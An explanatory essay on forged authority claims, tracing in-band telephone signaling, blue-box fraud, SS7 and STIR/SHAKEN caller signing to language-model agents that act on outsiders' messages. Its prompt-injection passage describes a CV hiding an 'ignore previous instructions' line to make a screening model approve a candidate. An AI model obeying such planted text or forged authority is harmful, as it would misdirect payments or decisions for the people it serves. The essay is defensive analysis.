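# Forged authority over authenticated channels: what telephone signaling and email fraud teach about language-model agents

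## What a channel can confirm and what a message can only claim

Forged authority is a false claim in a message that the author, or someone the author quotes, has the right to order something. The claim can arrive over a channel that is working correctly. A telephone company may identify exactly which line a call came from, and a mail server may verify which domain signed an email, while the caller or sender lies about their name, their job or what their employer has approved. Telephone companies, mail providers and banks have dealt with versions of this problem for decades. The problem has returned with language-model agents, which read messages from outsiders and can pay invoices or change records in response.

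### Control and content

Any system that handles messages acts on part of what it receives as a command, and this part is called control. The rest is content, which the system carries, stores or considers without obeying. For example, a postal worker acts on the address on an envelope and delivers the letter inside, whatever orders the letter contains.

In-band signaling means sending control over the same path as content. Somebody who says "new paragraph" while dictating a letter is signaling in-band, because the typist hears the instruction in the same voice as the letter and has to work out not to type it. Out-of-band signaling means sending control over a path that content cannot enter. If the person dictating marks the layout on a separate sheet, nothing in the dictation can change it.

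A touch-tone telephone resembles the dictation in that the tones that route the call travel along the same copper wire as the conversation, in the same range of pitch. Long-distance networks also once used a 2,600 Hz control tone in the voice path, and callers learned to make it themselves. Such in-band designs are common because one path is simpler to build than two, but they let anyone who can supply content also try to supply control signals.

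### Who is speaking, and what they may order

Authentication means checking that a message came from a given line, server, account or key holder. A bank cashier does it by comparing a customer's face with their passport photograph. Authorization means deciding whether an identified party may order a given action. The cashier does this by looking up whether the customer may draw on the account, since a genuine passport does not establish that.

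In *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) defined authentication as answering "Who said this?" and authorization as answering "Who is trusted to access this?". In their model of security for networked computers, a guard program examines every request for a file or device. It identifies the source of the request from the channel on which the request arrived, and reads the access rule from a list usually stored with the file or device. It does not use the requester's own account of what he may do.

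Engineers sometimes use "authentication" more broadly. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines it as verifying a claim that a person or system has a certain attribute. That attribute could be an identity, or a job title if somebody held evidence for it. The glossary splits the process into an identification step, which presents the claimed attribute, and a verification step, which presents evidence for it. A caller who gives a name and a title has completed only the identification step.

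An authority claim is a statement in a message that its author, or someone it quotes, has the right to order something. A child makes one by telling the babysitter, "Mum said I could stay up." The babysitter knows who is speaking, but confirming the child's identity doesn't confirm that Mum gave permission. If she didn't, the child has forged her authority over an authenticated channel.

Lampson and colleagues describe the babysitter's difficulty with the notation A | B, meaning "A quoting B". They warn that the quotation doesn't prove B said anything, since A may be mistaken or lying. To treat the child's words as the mother's, the babysitter needs to know that the child "speaks for" her. A speaks for B if, whenever A says something, a listener may believe that B says it too. B can create this relation by saying that A speaks for B, and so can someone who already speaks for B. The mother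 creates it if she tells the babysitter herself that her son may choose his own bedtime, but the son cannot create it by announcing it.

### Five questions that a recipient may confuse

Somebody who asks whether a request is "really from" the supplier, the bank or the boss may mean any of the following:

1. Which line, server or key delivered the message?
2. Which account or organization does that line, server or key belong to?
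3. Who wrote the words?
4. Does the writer hold the authority claimed?
5. Is the request current, and meant for this recipient?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. For example, a signature may verify under a certain key, but anyone can generate a key, so the result means little until some record ties the key to a name. Lampson and colleagues say the same of a message from a numbered terminal port, which isn't very interesting until the recipient can deduce who must have sent it. A certificate is one record that ties a key to a name. It is a signed statement, and a recipient who relies on it depends on whoever issued it.

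Knowing who owns an account does not show who wrote a message sent from it. Assistants write from their managers' accounts, colleagues share mailboxes, and thieves steal passwords. The designers of email allowed for the innocent cases with two header fields, both filled in by the sending side. *Email Author Header Field* (Crocker, 2021) explains that the From field indicates the author of the content, while the Sender field indicates who first handled the message on the author's behalf. Microsoft's *What do we mean when we refer to the 'sender' of an email?* quotes the mail standard's example of a secretary who sends a message for someone else, where the secretary's mailbox goes in the Sender field and the author's in the From field.

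A known writer may still lack authority. A sales assistant writing from a real account at a supplier may have no right to change where customers send their money. Authority can also be partial. Lampson and colleagues mention a weaker form of "speaks for" that covers only certain statements, such as requests to read one file. Similarly, an accountant might speak for a company on the amount of an invoice but not on its bank details.

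Even a proper order from the right person can go out of date. Shirey notes that proof of where data came from holds for data that "may have originated at any time in the past", and does not depend on any association between the originator and the recipient. Anyone with the signer's public key can verify the signature, so a signed payment order still verifies if it arrives a second time or reaches a different company. The signed text needs to include a date, a serial number and the name of the party who should act on it so that recipients can recognize a repeated or misdirected order.

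Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1990), in *A Logic of Authentication*, built several of these gaps into a formal system for analyzing security protocols. A recipient P gets from a message X to a belief in X by three rules, where Q is the supposed sender:

- P believes that key K belongs to Q, and P sees X signed with K. Therefore P believes that Q said X, at some time.
- P believes that Q said X, and P believes that X is fresh, meaning that nobody sent X before the current exchange began. Therefore P believes that Q believes X now.
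- P believes that Q believes X, and P believes that Q controls X, meaning that Q is an authority on the matter. Therefore P believes X.

Each rule needs a premise that the previous rule did not supply. Without freshness, the recipient is left with something Q once said. Without control, the recipient knows Q's present opinion and has no reason to act on it. (The logic takes up freshness before authority, and the list of questions has them the other way round. Nothing hangs on the order, because neither answer yields the other.)

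The logic is less useful when the sender lies. Burrows and colleagues consider only the beliefs of trustworthy parties, so their rules assume that Q believed X when Q said it. The rules also have no separate step for establishing authorship, because they assume that only Q, or someone Q trusts, has the secret key. The premise that Q controls X is usually one of the assumptions that the analyst writes down before the first message. That is a sensible way to check a protocol, but a forged authority claim does harm when the recipient accepts this premise from the message itself instead of establishing it beforehand.

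### Language models and agents

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a large language model as an AI model that is trained on large amounts of text and performs language-related tasks such as generating, translating or summarizing text. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each time working from a single sequence of tokens called the context window. That sequence contains the developer's instructions, the user's request, an email that the software has just fetched and the model's own earlier output.

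An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act. The model writes a tool call, such as a payment order with an amount and an account number. Ordinary software then executes the call and puts the result back into the context window. Bengio and colleagues' definition adds that an agent pursues goals with little or no human oversight, so the payment order may reach the bank without anyone reviewing it.

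Prompt injection is text supplied as content that a language model follows as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The attack can work, David C explains, because the model predicts a likely next token from all the text so far, with no inherent distinction between data and instructions. Telephone engineers would call the context window an in-band channel because it carries both content and control.

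Prompt injection and forged authority overlap but are different faults. The agent should never have taken orders from the CV. An agent that processes suppliers' payment requests, however, is supposed to act on what suppliers write, within limits. A false request can mislead this agent without any hidden command, as it would a clerk, because the agent correctly recognizes a payment request but wrongly accepts its contents.

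### A request to send 48,000 euros to a new account

Suppose a manufacturer owes a supplier 48,000 euros. A week before the money is due, the manufacturer receives a request to pay it into a new bank account. The request might come by telephone, from a caller who says she is the supplier's head of finance. It might come by email under the same name. Or the supplier's agent might send it to the manufacturer's payment agent, over a connection the two companies set up the year before.

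All three channels provide some information about which line, server or key delivered a message. The manufacturer's telephone company can tell which network handed over the call, although the clerk sees only a number on a display. The manufacturer's mail server can identify the machine that connected to it and can run SPF, DKIM and DMARC, the standard checks on sending domains. For the agent's message, software verifies the key at the far end of the connection.

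Of the three channels, the agent connection gives the best evidence of whose key, domain or line was used, because the manufacturer recorded the key under the supplier's name when the companies set up the link. The email's domain may be the supplier's, or it may differ by one letter and belong to somebody else. The number on the clerk's display may match the one on the supplier's invoices, but that identifies the line only if the display is accurate.

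The agent connection has no advantage in showing who wrote the words. On the telephone, the clerk hears a voice she may recognize. The head of finance, her assistant or anyone with her password could have written the email. A language model wrote the agent's message, and it may have followed instructions from the supplier's staff or copied the new account number from an email that a stranger sent to the supplier that morning. The connection uses the same key in both cases. At best, the manufacturer can establish that the supplier's agent is quoting the head of finance, but not whether she said it.

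The supplier's internal arrangements determine whether she may redirect the payment. The manufacturer can know this if the supplier settled the matter earlier, for example in a contract that lists who may change bank details. A sentence in the request such as "our board has approved this" adds another claim of authority but no evidence. The manufacturer must also decide whether this clerk or this payment agent may alter a supplier's record and release 48,000 euros. The supplier cannot make that decision for the manufacturer, even if the request is genuine.

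A live caller who answers questions about this week's invoice gives some assurance that the request is current and meant for the manufacturer. The email, however, might be a copy of a real notice that the supplier has since withdrawn or addressed to another customer. The agents' software can reject copies and misdirected messages if its designers have the signature cover a serial number, a date and the recipient's name.

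The manufacturer cannot refuse every request that fails a check, because some of those requests are legitimate. Suppliers change banks, and a head of finance may call about it from a hotel telephone whose number the clerk has never seen. Her request would fail the check on the phone number even though it was true, current and within her authority. A clerk who refused every such call would eventually send 48,000 euros to an account the supplier had closed.

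## How telephone switches came to obey tones from callers

The Bell System, the group of companies under AT&T that ran most American telephone service, automated long-distance calling in the 1940s and 1950s. Long-distance calls traveled over trunks, lines that each joined two switches and carried one call at a time. The two switches had to signal each other when the trunk was free, when a call was starting and which number to ring.

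Older equipment signaled with direct current. One end opened or closed a circuit, which moved a relay (an electrically operated switch) at the other end. This worked only over fairly short distances and on lines with a direct-current path (Weaver and Newell, 1954, *In-Band Single-Frequency Signaling*). Many long-distance lines had no such path because they were carrier lines, which fit several conversations onto the same wires by shifting each one to its own band of frequencies.

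Bell's engineers had three ways to send signals between switches. They could give the signals a separate telegraph channel, use the signaling built into some newer carrier equipment at 3,700 Hz, just outside the speech band, or put a tone in the voice path itself. This in-band tone would work on any line good enough for conversation, whatever its length or type, with no loss of bandwidth and no extra equipment along the way. Speech and signals seldom needed the path at the same time, because most signals come before or after the conversation. Bell therefore preferred the in-band tone for nationwide dialing and kept the alternatives for shorter trunks.

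### One tone for the state of the trunk, two for each digit

In single-frequency signaling, a steady tone means that the trunk is idle and silence means that it is in use, which keeps the line quiet while people talk. Each end sends its own tone, and the calling end stops its tone to claim the trunk. The called end may then turn its tone off and on again to show that it is ready for the number. When somebody answers, the called end stops its tone too. It resumes the tone if that person hangs up, and the calling end resumes its own tone when it releases the trunk.

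The same tone can carry the number as a series of short pulses, like those of a rotary dial. Multi-frequency signaling is faster. It uses six tones, from 700 to 1,700 Hz in steps of 200, and sends two of them together for each digit. Six tones make fifteen pairs, so ten can stand for digits and the others for control signals, such as "a number follows" and "the number is complete". The digit 5 is 900 Hz with 1,300 Hz, for example. (The keys on a customer's touch-tone telephone make different pairs, so an ordinary customer pressing them does not send these signals.)

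### A filter against vowels

The tone receiver had to stay connected to the voice path throughout a call to detect when the call ended, so it also received everything the callers said. If a voice contained enough of the signaling frequency, the receiver could respond as if it were a signal and disconnect the call.

The main protection was what Weaver and Newell call guard action. The receiver splits incoming sound into a narrow band around the signaling frequency and nearly everything else in the voice range. Sound in the narrow band produces a voltage that pushes the relay towards operating, and the remaining sound produces an opposing voltage. The guard ratio measures how much more heavily the opposing sound counts. *Single-Frequency Signaling System for Supervision and Dialing over Long-Distance Telephone Trunks* (Newell and Weaver, 1951) had defined it as the ratio of the two voltages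 when equal amounts of guard frequency and signal frequency arrive separately. They measured the guard at its most sensitive frequency.

Leaving out much of the circuit, the relay operates when

s − r × g > t, for at least d milliseconds

where s is the strength of the sound near the signaling frequency, g is the strength of the rest, r is the guard ratio, t is a threshold and d is a minimum duration. Weaver and Newell found a guard ratio of 6 to 10 decibels practicable, which makes r between 2 and about 3.2. At the lower figure, a vowel with plenty of energy at 2,600 Hz still fails if the rest of its sound is half as strong. The engineers couldn't raise the ratio much further, because noise on the line also counts towards g and would have blocked genuine signals.

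Engineers narrowed the signal band for the same reason they added the guard, to let in less of a caller's voice. The band was 60 to 75 Hz wide at the power used for dialing. Anything much narrower would have missed genuine tones, because oscillators drift and carrier equipment shifts frequencies slightly. A limiter also reduced the effect of very loud speech.

Requiring a tone to last longer helps the receiver distinguish it from speech, because few speech sounds hold one pitch for long. But the shortest parts of a dialing signal could last only 30 milliseconds, so the receiver could not always require a long tone. The 1,600 Hz version of the system required 100 milliseconds of tone during a conversation and responded faster during dialing.

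Finally, the engineers chose the highest frequency that the line could reliably carry. Speech energy generally falls as frequency rises above 1,000 Hz, so voices interfere less with a high signaling tone. Some lines could carry nothing above 1,600 Hz, and their receivers needed a stronger guard and extra timing circuits. Where a line could handle 2,600 Hz, Weaver and Newell's new unit was half the size and cost less than half as much.

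### The imitation tests

To measure the effect of frequency, Weaver and Newell built receivers that were as alike as possible except for the tone that operated them, which was 800, 1,350, 1,800, 2,400 or 2,600 Hz. All the receivers had a guard ratio of 6 decibels and a minimum duration of 50 milliseconds. Weaver and Newell connected them in New York to trunks serving Boston, Toronto, Buffalo, Pittsburgh, Washington and Miami, and counted false signals, meaning signals they had not sent, over about 9,000 calls for the 800 Hz receiver and about 20,000 for the others. False signals became much rarer as the frequency rose, and the city at the other end made no detectable difference.

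Vowels caused most of the false signals, and nearly all of those came from women's voices. At 2,600 Hz, the long "e" in "feet" accounted for over 90 percent. A sustained long "e" can be strong at high frequencies and weak between 500 and 2,000 Hz, so it supplies the signal with little of the sound that would counteract it.

In another series, using only 2,600 Hz receivers, the engineers tried to identify the sound behind each of 69 false operations. Speech caused 48, and an adult whistling caused two. Feedback or brief electrical disturbances in the circuit caused ten, a spurt of tone caused one, and eight remained uncertain. Weaver and Newell do not say how many calls this series covered, so readers cannot calculate an error rate. For the 1,600 Hz system, they had reported in 1951 that speech caused an average of fewer than one false operation per 1,000 conversations.

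### Why the error rate said little about deliberate imitation

In 1951, Newell and Weaver listed speech, music, noise, the telephone plant's own tones and "other energies on the voice channel" as possible false signals. The 1954 paper adds disturbances from relays and feedback. All of these might resemble the tone by accident, and neither paper discusses a caller who produces it on purpose.

Guard action does nothing against such a caller, because a pure 2,600 Hz tone has almost no energy at other frequencies. With g close to zero, the test becomes s > t. Raising the guard ratio makes the receiver stricter with vowels but doesn't change this result. A receiver that rejected the caller's tone would also have to reject the network's, because they are the same sound. Loudness and length would not reliably distinguish them either, since a caller can turn up the volume or hold a note for longer.

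The rate of one in 1,000 is an average over ordinary calls, in which speech occasionally set off the receiver by chance. It was useful to Bell, which wanted to know how many customers would lose their calls, but it puts no limit on how often callers could set off the receiver deliberately. If 1,000 people played a 2,600 Hz tone into the telephone, nearly all of them might succeed.

Accidental and deliberate signals also have different consequences. A woman whose long "e" resembles the disconnect signal only loses her call. Someone who can produce that signal reliably can then pause for the right length of time and send a telephone number in pairs of tones to make a new connection.

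The two whistles deserved more attention than their share of the 69 suggests, because they showed that a person could operate the relay without equipment. Both were presumably accidental, but anyone who wanted to operate the relay deliberately could practice.

The 1951 system included a filter that might have stopped callers from controlling switches with tones. On some trunks, it removed the signaling frequency from the sound entering the line while an operator was dialing, so that stray sound could not disturb the dialing. Bell normally switched the filter out during conversation. If it had stayed in, it would have removed a caller's control tone, along with a narrow band of the voice, before the network added its own tone. Newell and Weaver don't discuss this use, but they were solving a different problem.

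### Ralph Barclay's calls in 1961

In 1960, Ralph Barclay, an 18-year-old engineering student, came across a new issue of Bell's technical journal in a university library, according to Washington State Magazine. Breen and Dahlbom's *Signaling Systems for Control of Telephone Switching* (1960), an article in that issue, listed the pairs of tones for the digits. Barclay built a device to produce them, of the kind later called a blue box.

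The device described in the FBI (1961) file on his case had seven transistor oscillators, enough for the six digit tones and the control tone. To make a call from Ephrata, Washington, he first dialed directory information in Seattle, which was free. The table shows the steps of such a call. Its first and last columns come mainly from the FBI's account, and the middle one is based on Weaver and Newell's list of signals.

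| What the caller did | What it meant at the distant switch | What the billing record showed |
|---|---|---|
| Dialed directory information | A new call had arrived for the information operator | A free call to information |
| Spoke to the operator, who then hung up | The called party had gone, but the calling end still held the trunk | The same call |
| Sent the control tone | The calling end had released the trunk, so the old connection could end | The same call, because the caller's own telephone was still off the hook |
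| Stopped the tone | The calling end had claimed the trunk for a new call | The same call |
| Sent a number in pairs of tones | An operator or another switch wanted that number | Nothing about the new number |
| Talked, then hung up | The new call was in progress, then over | A free call to information that had lasted many minutes |

The file gives the control tone as 2,800 cycles, probably a mistake for 2,600, and describes it as "locking up" the connection to Seattle. According to Weaver and Newell, the tone instead ended one call, and another began when the tone stopped. The caller's local switch detected neither change because it monitored the direct current in his line, which continued until he hung up.

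Users of the device also falsified the billing record simply by lying to the operator, who asked callers for their number and punched it on a card. A user gave any number beginning with the local prefix, Skyline, and the operator accepted it because the call had come in on the Skyline jack. The jack reliably identified the exchange, but the operator relied on the caller for the rest of the number.

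### What popular accounts get wrong

*John Thomas Draper* (Jericho, 2017) uses Phil Lapsley's history of the subject to show that John Draper learned about the blue box and the whistle trick from friends, years after Barclay, rather than inventing either. Popular accounts often credit the box to Draper, a telephone hobbyist known as Captain Crunch after the cereal that came with a toy whistle. The FBI file supports the conclusion that he did not invent the box, since it dates Barclay's arrest to September 1961.

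Bell's employee magazine repeated in 1978 that Draper used a whistle to break into the network and make free calls, but a whistle's uses were limited. At 2,600 Hz, it could release a trunk and seize it again. On trunks that accepted dial pulses, it could in principle also send a number as a series of short blasts. It could not send multi-frequency digits, because each requires two lower tones at once.

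Some hobbyists made the tones that controlled the switches by recording pairs of notes on an electric organ. *Secrets of the Little Blue Box*, Ron Rosenbaum's 1971 magazine article that made the subject famous (reprinted by Slate in 2011), describes how they found the right pairs. The hardest part of the attack was therefore learning the frequencies, which Bell had published.

Sources disagree about when Bell published the signaling frequencies and when it adopted tone signaling. The Computer History Museum credits both the 1954 and the 1960 articles with listing the frequencies, but the 1954 article gives only the single-frequency tones and refers readers to a 1949 paper for the digit pairs. Orth, in *For Whom Ma Bell Tolls Not*, dates the change to tone signaling to the mid-1960s and describes a system of 12 tones, but Bell's engineers had described a working version in 1951, and the digit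 signals used six tones. Orth is right that the flaw was sending control signals over the same circuit as speech.

### Detection, prosecution and different tones

The telephone company discovered Barclay through its call records. Staff reviewing tickets for free calls noticed that many calls to information had lasted for minutes, longer than anyone needs an information operator. They traced the calls, and the user was talking to Redwood City, California, at the time of the arrest. The company then put decoders on other suspect lines to pick up the digit tones.

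This kind of detection worked because the caller controlled the switch but not all of the billing record. According to Phrack, a hacker magazine, Bell's automatic billing equipment recorded on punched tape the number dialed and the times when the caller picked up the telephone, somebody answered, and the caller hung up. A blue box could hide the final destination from this record but not the length of the call, so a half-hour conversation could not pass for a brief inquiry.

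In *Fun with Dick and Jane*, a 1978 article in Bell's magazine, Gum and Oxford report that Bell Laboratories developed equipment in the 1960s that automatically scanned trunks for fraud. They report that police arrested 160 users of electronic fraud devices in 1976 and that courts convicted 144 of them. An unnamed hobbyist told the same magazine that blue boxes still worked. Gum and Oxford put Bell's losses from all long-distance fraud, including false credit card numbers and calls charged to strangers, at about $27 million in the previous year. Bell could prove losses of about $1 million a year from electronic devices, although Gum and Oxford thought the true figure might be many times greater.

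The federal prosecutor in Spokane left Barclay's case to the local authorities, and his counterpart in Seattle doubted that the wire fraud law applied, comparing the device to a slug in a pay telephone. Barclay pleaded guilty to a local misdemeanor and received a suspended fine of $100. Federal courts later convicted blue-box users of wire fraud. In *Hanna v. U.S.* (1969), the Supreme Court declined to review one such conviction, although all the evidence came from the telephone company's tap on the defendant's line or from leads the tap produced.

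Testimony from the 1970s gives a better idea of how much work a conviction took. Full Disclosure's *Death of the Blue Box* (1991) reprints evidence that telephone company lawyers and an FBI agent gave to the National Wiretap Commission. Over roughly six months in 1973, a Las Vegas telephone company gave the FBI about 32 suspect numbers, some of which had supposedly been used for 20- or 30-minute calls to an airline's information desk. Five cases led to indictments, and prosecutors declined seven others. In one of the declined cases, a man had built a box two and a half feet long, and his wife used it to call her mother once a week.

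The main difficulty was identifying the user, because the company could show that a device was operating on a certain line but not who was using it. As far as the FBI agent knew, federal law did not forbid making or owning a blue box, so investigators had to connect a person with a specific call. In Las Vegas, his colleagues waited in the field with a search warrant. When the device was in use, a telephone company technician called him, and he radioed the others to go in. The witnesses doubted that this would work in a city of apartment towers. In another case, investigators suspected somebody in a California mansion with about 90 rooms, and they identified one of the users only through a chance arrest and a limited voice recording.

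Changing the tones offered little protection, because a caller could learn and reproduce any new tone in the voice band. International circuits already used other frequencies (one standard used 2,040 and 2,400 Hz), and hobbyists in Europe built boxes for those. The 3,700 Hz signals that Weaver and Newell had described in 1954 were safer because they lay outside the voice path, where a caller's tones could not reach, but they needed carrier equipment designed for them. Bell eventually moved its signals to a separate network, both to reduce fraud and to connect calls faster. According to the *Bell System Technical Journal* (1978), a call over several trunks could take 10 to 20 seconds to connect, and signaling took up most of that time.

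## What a separate signaling network fixed, and how false caller identity survived

In May 1976, Bell linked a long-distance switch in Madison, Wisconsin, to one in Chicago with a new system, Common Channel Interoffice Signaling (CCIS). The switches' processors exchanged messages over a data link, so the switches no longer needed to send tones over the trunks. One link could serve many trunks. To set up a call, one processor sent the other a message identifying the trunk and the number to ring.

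A caller on one of those trunks could still play 2,600 Hz into the telephone, and the person at the other end would hear it, but no equipment on the trunk treated it as a signal. Dahlbom and Ryan's *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling*, a companion article to Ritchie and Menard (1978), describes the new links as "completely independent of the communication paths used by customers". Bell's engineers had worked since the early 1950s on receivers that could tell a voice from a signal, a distinction that receivers on CCIS trunks no longer had to make.

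### Four reasons to replace the tones

Ritchie and Menard describe several limits of the old system. It was slow, taking one or two seconds on each link of a call. It could also carry very little information. Switches could report the state of a trunk in both directions and send a telephone number in one, but they could not add instructions for special handling. During a conversation, they could signal only that the call was over. The system was also expensive, because every voice channel needed signaling equipment at both ends.

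The remaining limit was that signals shared a path with customers' calls, which exposed the signals to interference and fraud. The overview mentions fraud only briefly and covers equipment failures in more detail. These could stop the tones on many trunks at once. A switch claimed a trunk by stopping its tone, so one fault could look like a rush of new calls and seriously disrupt a switching office.

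Engineers had known about these limits for years, but the tones suited electromechanical switches, and Bell had invested heavily in both. A new signaling system looked worthwhile only in the early 1960s, when engineers recognized that the electronic switches already in development would eventually dominate the network.

Separate signaling was much older than the blue box. In 1922, Bell began a trial between New York and Philadelphia in which a single telegraph circuit carried the signals for 30 trunks. The equipment stayed in service through the 1940s, but it spread to few other cities because few routes had enough trunks to justify it and the mechanical parts were costly to maintain. Bell therefore had a design that callers could not have controlled with tones, but it chose in-band tones for most of the network because they were cheaper.

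Separation also had a drawback: switches lost a built-in test of the voice path. When a number traveled as tones over a trunk, its arrival showed that the trunk worked. With the signals on a separate network, two switches could set up a call on a dead line. The designers of CCITT No. 6, the nearly identical international system, had to add a separate test of the voice path, and after field trials they decided to run it on each link in turn.

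The change took years, and Bell expected CCIS to serve only about 80 percent of its trunks between long-distance switches by 1985. In 1978, undersea cables and satellite circuits still used an in-band system with tones of 2,400 and 2,600 Hz.

### What a customer's tones can still do

CCIS connected switches to one another but did not reach the customer's telephone. A touch-tone telephone on an ordinary line still sends its digits in-band. A caller can use those digits to request only a few things, which protects the network.

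The local switch collects the customer's keypad tones at the start of a call and treats them as a request from one known line. The customer can ask for a connection to a number, or for a service such as call forwarding if the line has it. No combination of keys means "release this long-distance trunk" or "record this as a free call". Once the switch has connected the call, it generally does not act on the tones. A bank's telephone menu at the far end may act on them, but only by offering the choices the bank has programmed.

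CCIS also made it practical to check some of what customers dialed. Ritchie and Menard expected it to automate credit-card, collect and third-party calls by looking up the customer's information in a database. Operators in Barclay's time, who asked callers for their number, had no such record to consult. A lookup would reject an invented card number but accept a stolen one until the owner reported the theft, because knowing the number does not prove that the caller may charge calls to it.

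### Signaling System 7 and messages from other operators

Signaling System 7, which telephone companies began to adopt in the 1980s, carried control signals on a separate path from the calls and eventually connected operators around the world. Its designers assumed that everyone on that path was a trustworthy telephone company, which was reasonable when most countries had only one or a few. They gave the receiving network no way to authenticate where a message came from.

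Later, many more companies gained access to the signaling network, including mobile operators and firms that deliver text messages in bulk. A mobile network may receive a request for a customer's location or a report that the customer has moved to a network abroad. Each message includes a sender address but no signature that the recipient could check. People with their own access, or with access through a careless operator, have used false messages to locate telephones and intercept calls and texts.

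Operators now filter messages at the borders of their networks. A filter can reject a request that only the customer's own operator should make, or a report that puts a customer in two distant countries within minutes, but a plausible false message may still get through. Keeping callers off the control path stopped the blue box, but it did not protect against false messages from somebody already on that path.

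Separate signaling also gave callers something new to falsify, the calling number. Ritchie and Menard note that CCIS could send this number to a distant switch for services such as priority ringing. Telephone companies later showed it to customers as caller ID. When a call comes from an ordinary home line, the local switch can fill in the number itself. But business telephone systems and internet calling services often let the customer supply it, and the networks along the way pass it on.

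Some customers have good reason to display a number other than that of the line they're calling from. A company, for example, may want calls from its outgoing-only lines to show its main number. A fraudster can use the same feature to display a bank's number, which is called spoofing. He doesn't need access to the signaling network, because his provider puts the false number into the signaling message for him.

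### How a provider signs a call

The United States has tried to deal with spoofing through STIR/SHAKEN, a set of technical standards for signing calls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the country's telecommunications regulator, required telephone companies to use it in their internet-based networks by June 30, 2021, with some exceptions. A typical call goes through these steps, which the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) sets out:

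1. A customer starts a call and supplies a number to display. The originating provider is the company that puts the call onto the network.
2. The provider chooses an attestation level, A, B or C, according to what it knows about the customer and the customer's right to use the number.
3. The provider's software writes the number, the level and the provider's name into a small token called a PASSporT. It signs the token with a private key and attaches it to the message that sets up the call, together with the location of the matching public key.
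4. Any networks in between pass the token along.
5. The recipient's provider uses the public key to verify the signature. It can then take the level into account when it decides whether to connect the call, block it or label it as suspicious.

The token's main protection is its signature, although the FCC describes the token as encrypted. Anyone who handles the token can read it, and the signature shows whether somebody has altered it. The token also contains the number called and the time, so the recipient's provider can reject a copy attached to a different call or a much later one.

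The recipient's provider learns whose key it is using from the signer's certificate. In April 2026, 11 approved organizations could issue these certificates. An applicant must first obtain a credential under rules set by an industry body, the Governance Authority. To qualify, a company has to file a revenue form with the FCC, hold a company code and appear in the FCC's database of plans against robocalls (automated calls that usually play a recording).

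According to the FCC, a certificate is supposed to affirm that the provider is who it claims to be, that it may sign calls, and that its caller ID information is trustworthy. But a provider's identity and its authority to sign don't establish that its caller ID information is trustworthy. The FCC complains that the entry rules do not test whether an applicant is a legitimate business. A certificate is good evidence of who signed a call, but it gives very little evidence of how carefully that company checks its customers.

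### What level A asserts, and who asserts it

The levels come from a standard by the Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions (ATIS), an industry group:

- Level A, or full attestation, means that the provider put the call onto the network, can identify its customer through a direct relationship, and has verified the customer's association with the displayed number.
- Level B, or partial attestation, means that the provider put the call onto the network and can identify the customer, but has not verified the association with the number.
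- Level C, or gateway attestation, usually means that the provider has no relationship with whoever started the call, as when a call arrives from abroad. A provider may also use it when it cannot meet the conditions for A or B.

A provider that assigns level A claims to know that nobody has spoofed the number. Levels B and C mean that the provider doesn't know enough to be sure, not that somebody has spoofed it.

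The originating provider makes this assertion about its own paying customer. Neither the person the number belongs to nor the FCC takes part. ATIS lets each provider decide what counts as a legitimate right to a number, but reminds providers that their reputation may depend on how rigorous they are. The customer may also be another telephone company that resells the service, and then the provider may not know who the caller is.

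Suppose the request to move the 48,000 euros reached an American manufacturer by telephone, with the supplier's usual number on the display and level A attached. The manufacturer would know that a telephone company had vouched for its customer's right to use that number, but it would have no evidence that the caller was the head of finance or that she could change the supplier's bank details. A junior employee at the supplier would also get level A, as would a fraudster who gave the head of finance's name while calling from a number that his own provider had properly assigned to him.

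People who see the result on a telephone may think it means more than this. According to ABA Banking Journal's *FCC votes to issue ABA-supported ‘know your upstream provider’ proposal* (2026), a call with level A can qualify for a mark, such as a green check, meant to show that the call comes from a legitimate source.

### A cloned president and a borrowed number

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, voters received 9,581 calls in which a recorded, AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. The FCC's *Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024) describes how the calls reached them.

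The displayed number belonged to the spouse of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. The former chair was treasurer of a group asking Democrats to write in Biden's name in the primary, so a voter who recognized the number had some reason to believe the message. Neither spouse was involved in the calls or had approved the use of the number.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted he was responsible. His contractor, Voice Broadcasting Corp., used the equipment of a related company, Life Corp., which sent some of the calls to Lingo Telecom, a telephone company in Michigan. Lingo put 3,978 of them onto the public network and signed every one at level A.

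Lingo gave the FCC two explanations. In February 2024, it said that a switch had "inadvertently" signed Life's calls at that level. In March, it said that it had verified ownership of the number through its contract with Life. Its evidence was a one-page checkbox form that Lingo had drafted, dated July 2021. On the form, Life certified that it would identify its customers and that it had a verified association with the numbers it used. Lingo relied on this form alone and gave level A to all of Life's calls. The FCC found no sign that Lingo had checked the New Hampshire number or had any practice of reviewing the form.

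In Lampson and colleagues' terms, Lingo could at best quote a general promise that Life had made two and a half years before the calls. By signing at level A, Lingo instead claimed to know for itself that the customer could use this number. The voters' telephone companies could not tell the difference, because the false statement carried a genuine signature from a company with a genuine certificate.

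The FCC proposed a $2 million fine, or $1,000 for each of 2,000 calls its staff had verified. The law allowed up to $24,496 per violation. Shortly before the FCC issued its notice, Lingo disclosed that it had given level A to 13,235 calls from Life with that number. The FCC had no time to check the figure, so it left it out of the calculation. Lingo later settled for $1 million.

A careful check of the number would have kept these calls from getting level A, but it would not have revealed that the voice was fake. If Kramer had called from a number properly assigned to him, level A could have been correct, and voters would still have heard an imitation of the president, though they would not have seen a local Democrat's number beside the message.

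The case also shows that a signature can give investigators a named company to question, even when the signed statement can't be trusted. By January 31, ten days after the calls, an industry group that traces suspicious calls had identified Lingo as the originating provider. Such tracing relies partly on the information in signed tokens, according to the FCC.

### How well the levels predict robocalls

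TransNexus, which sells call-signing and anti-robocall software, publishes monthly figures on calls that hundreds of its customers receive from other telephone companies. In its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), 54.8 percent of calls arrived signed, the highest share the company had seen. Many of the unsigned calls probably crossed older networks, which cannot carry the token.

Robocalls made up 1.6 percent of the calls at level A, 3.8 percent at level B and 7.8 percent at level C, so a call at level C was almost five times as likely to be a robocall as one at level A. This difference can help a telephone company decide which calls to examine more closely.

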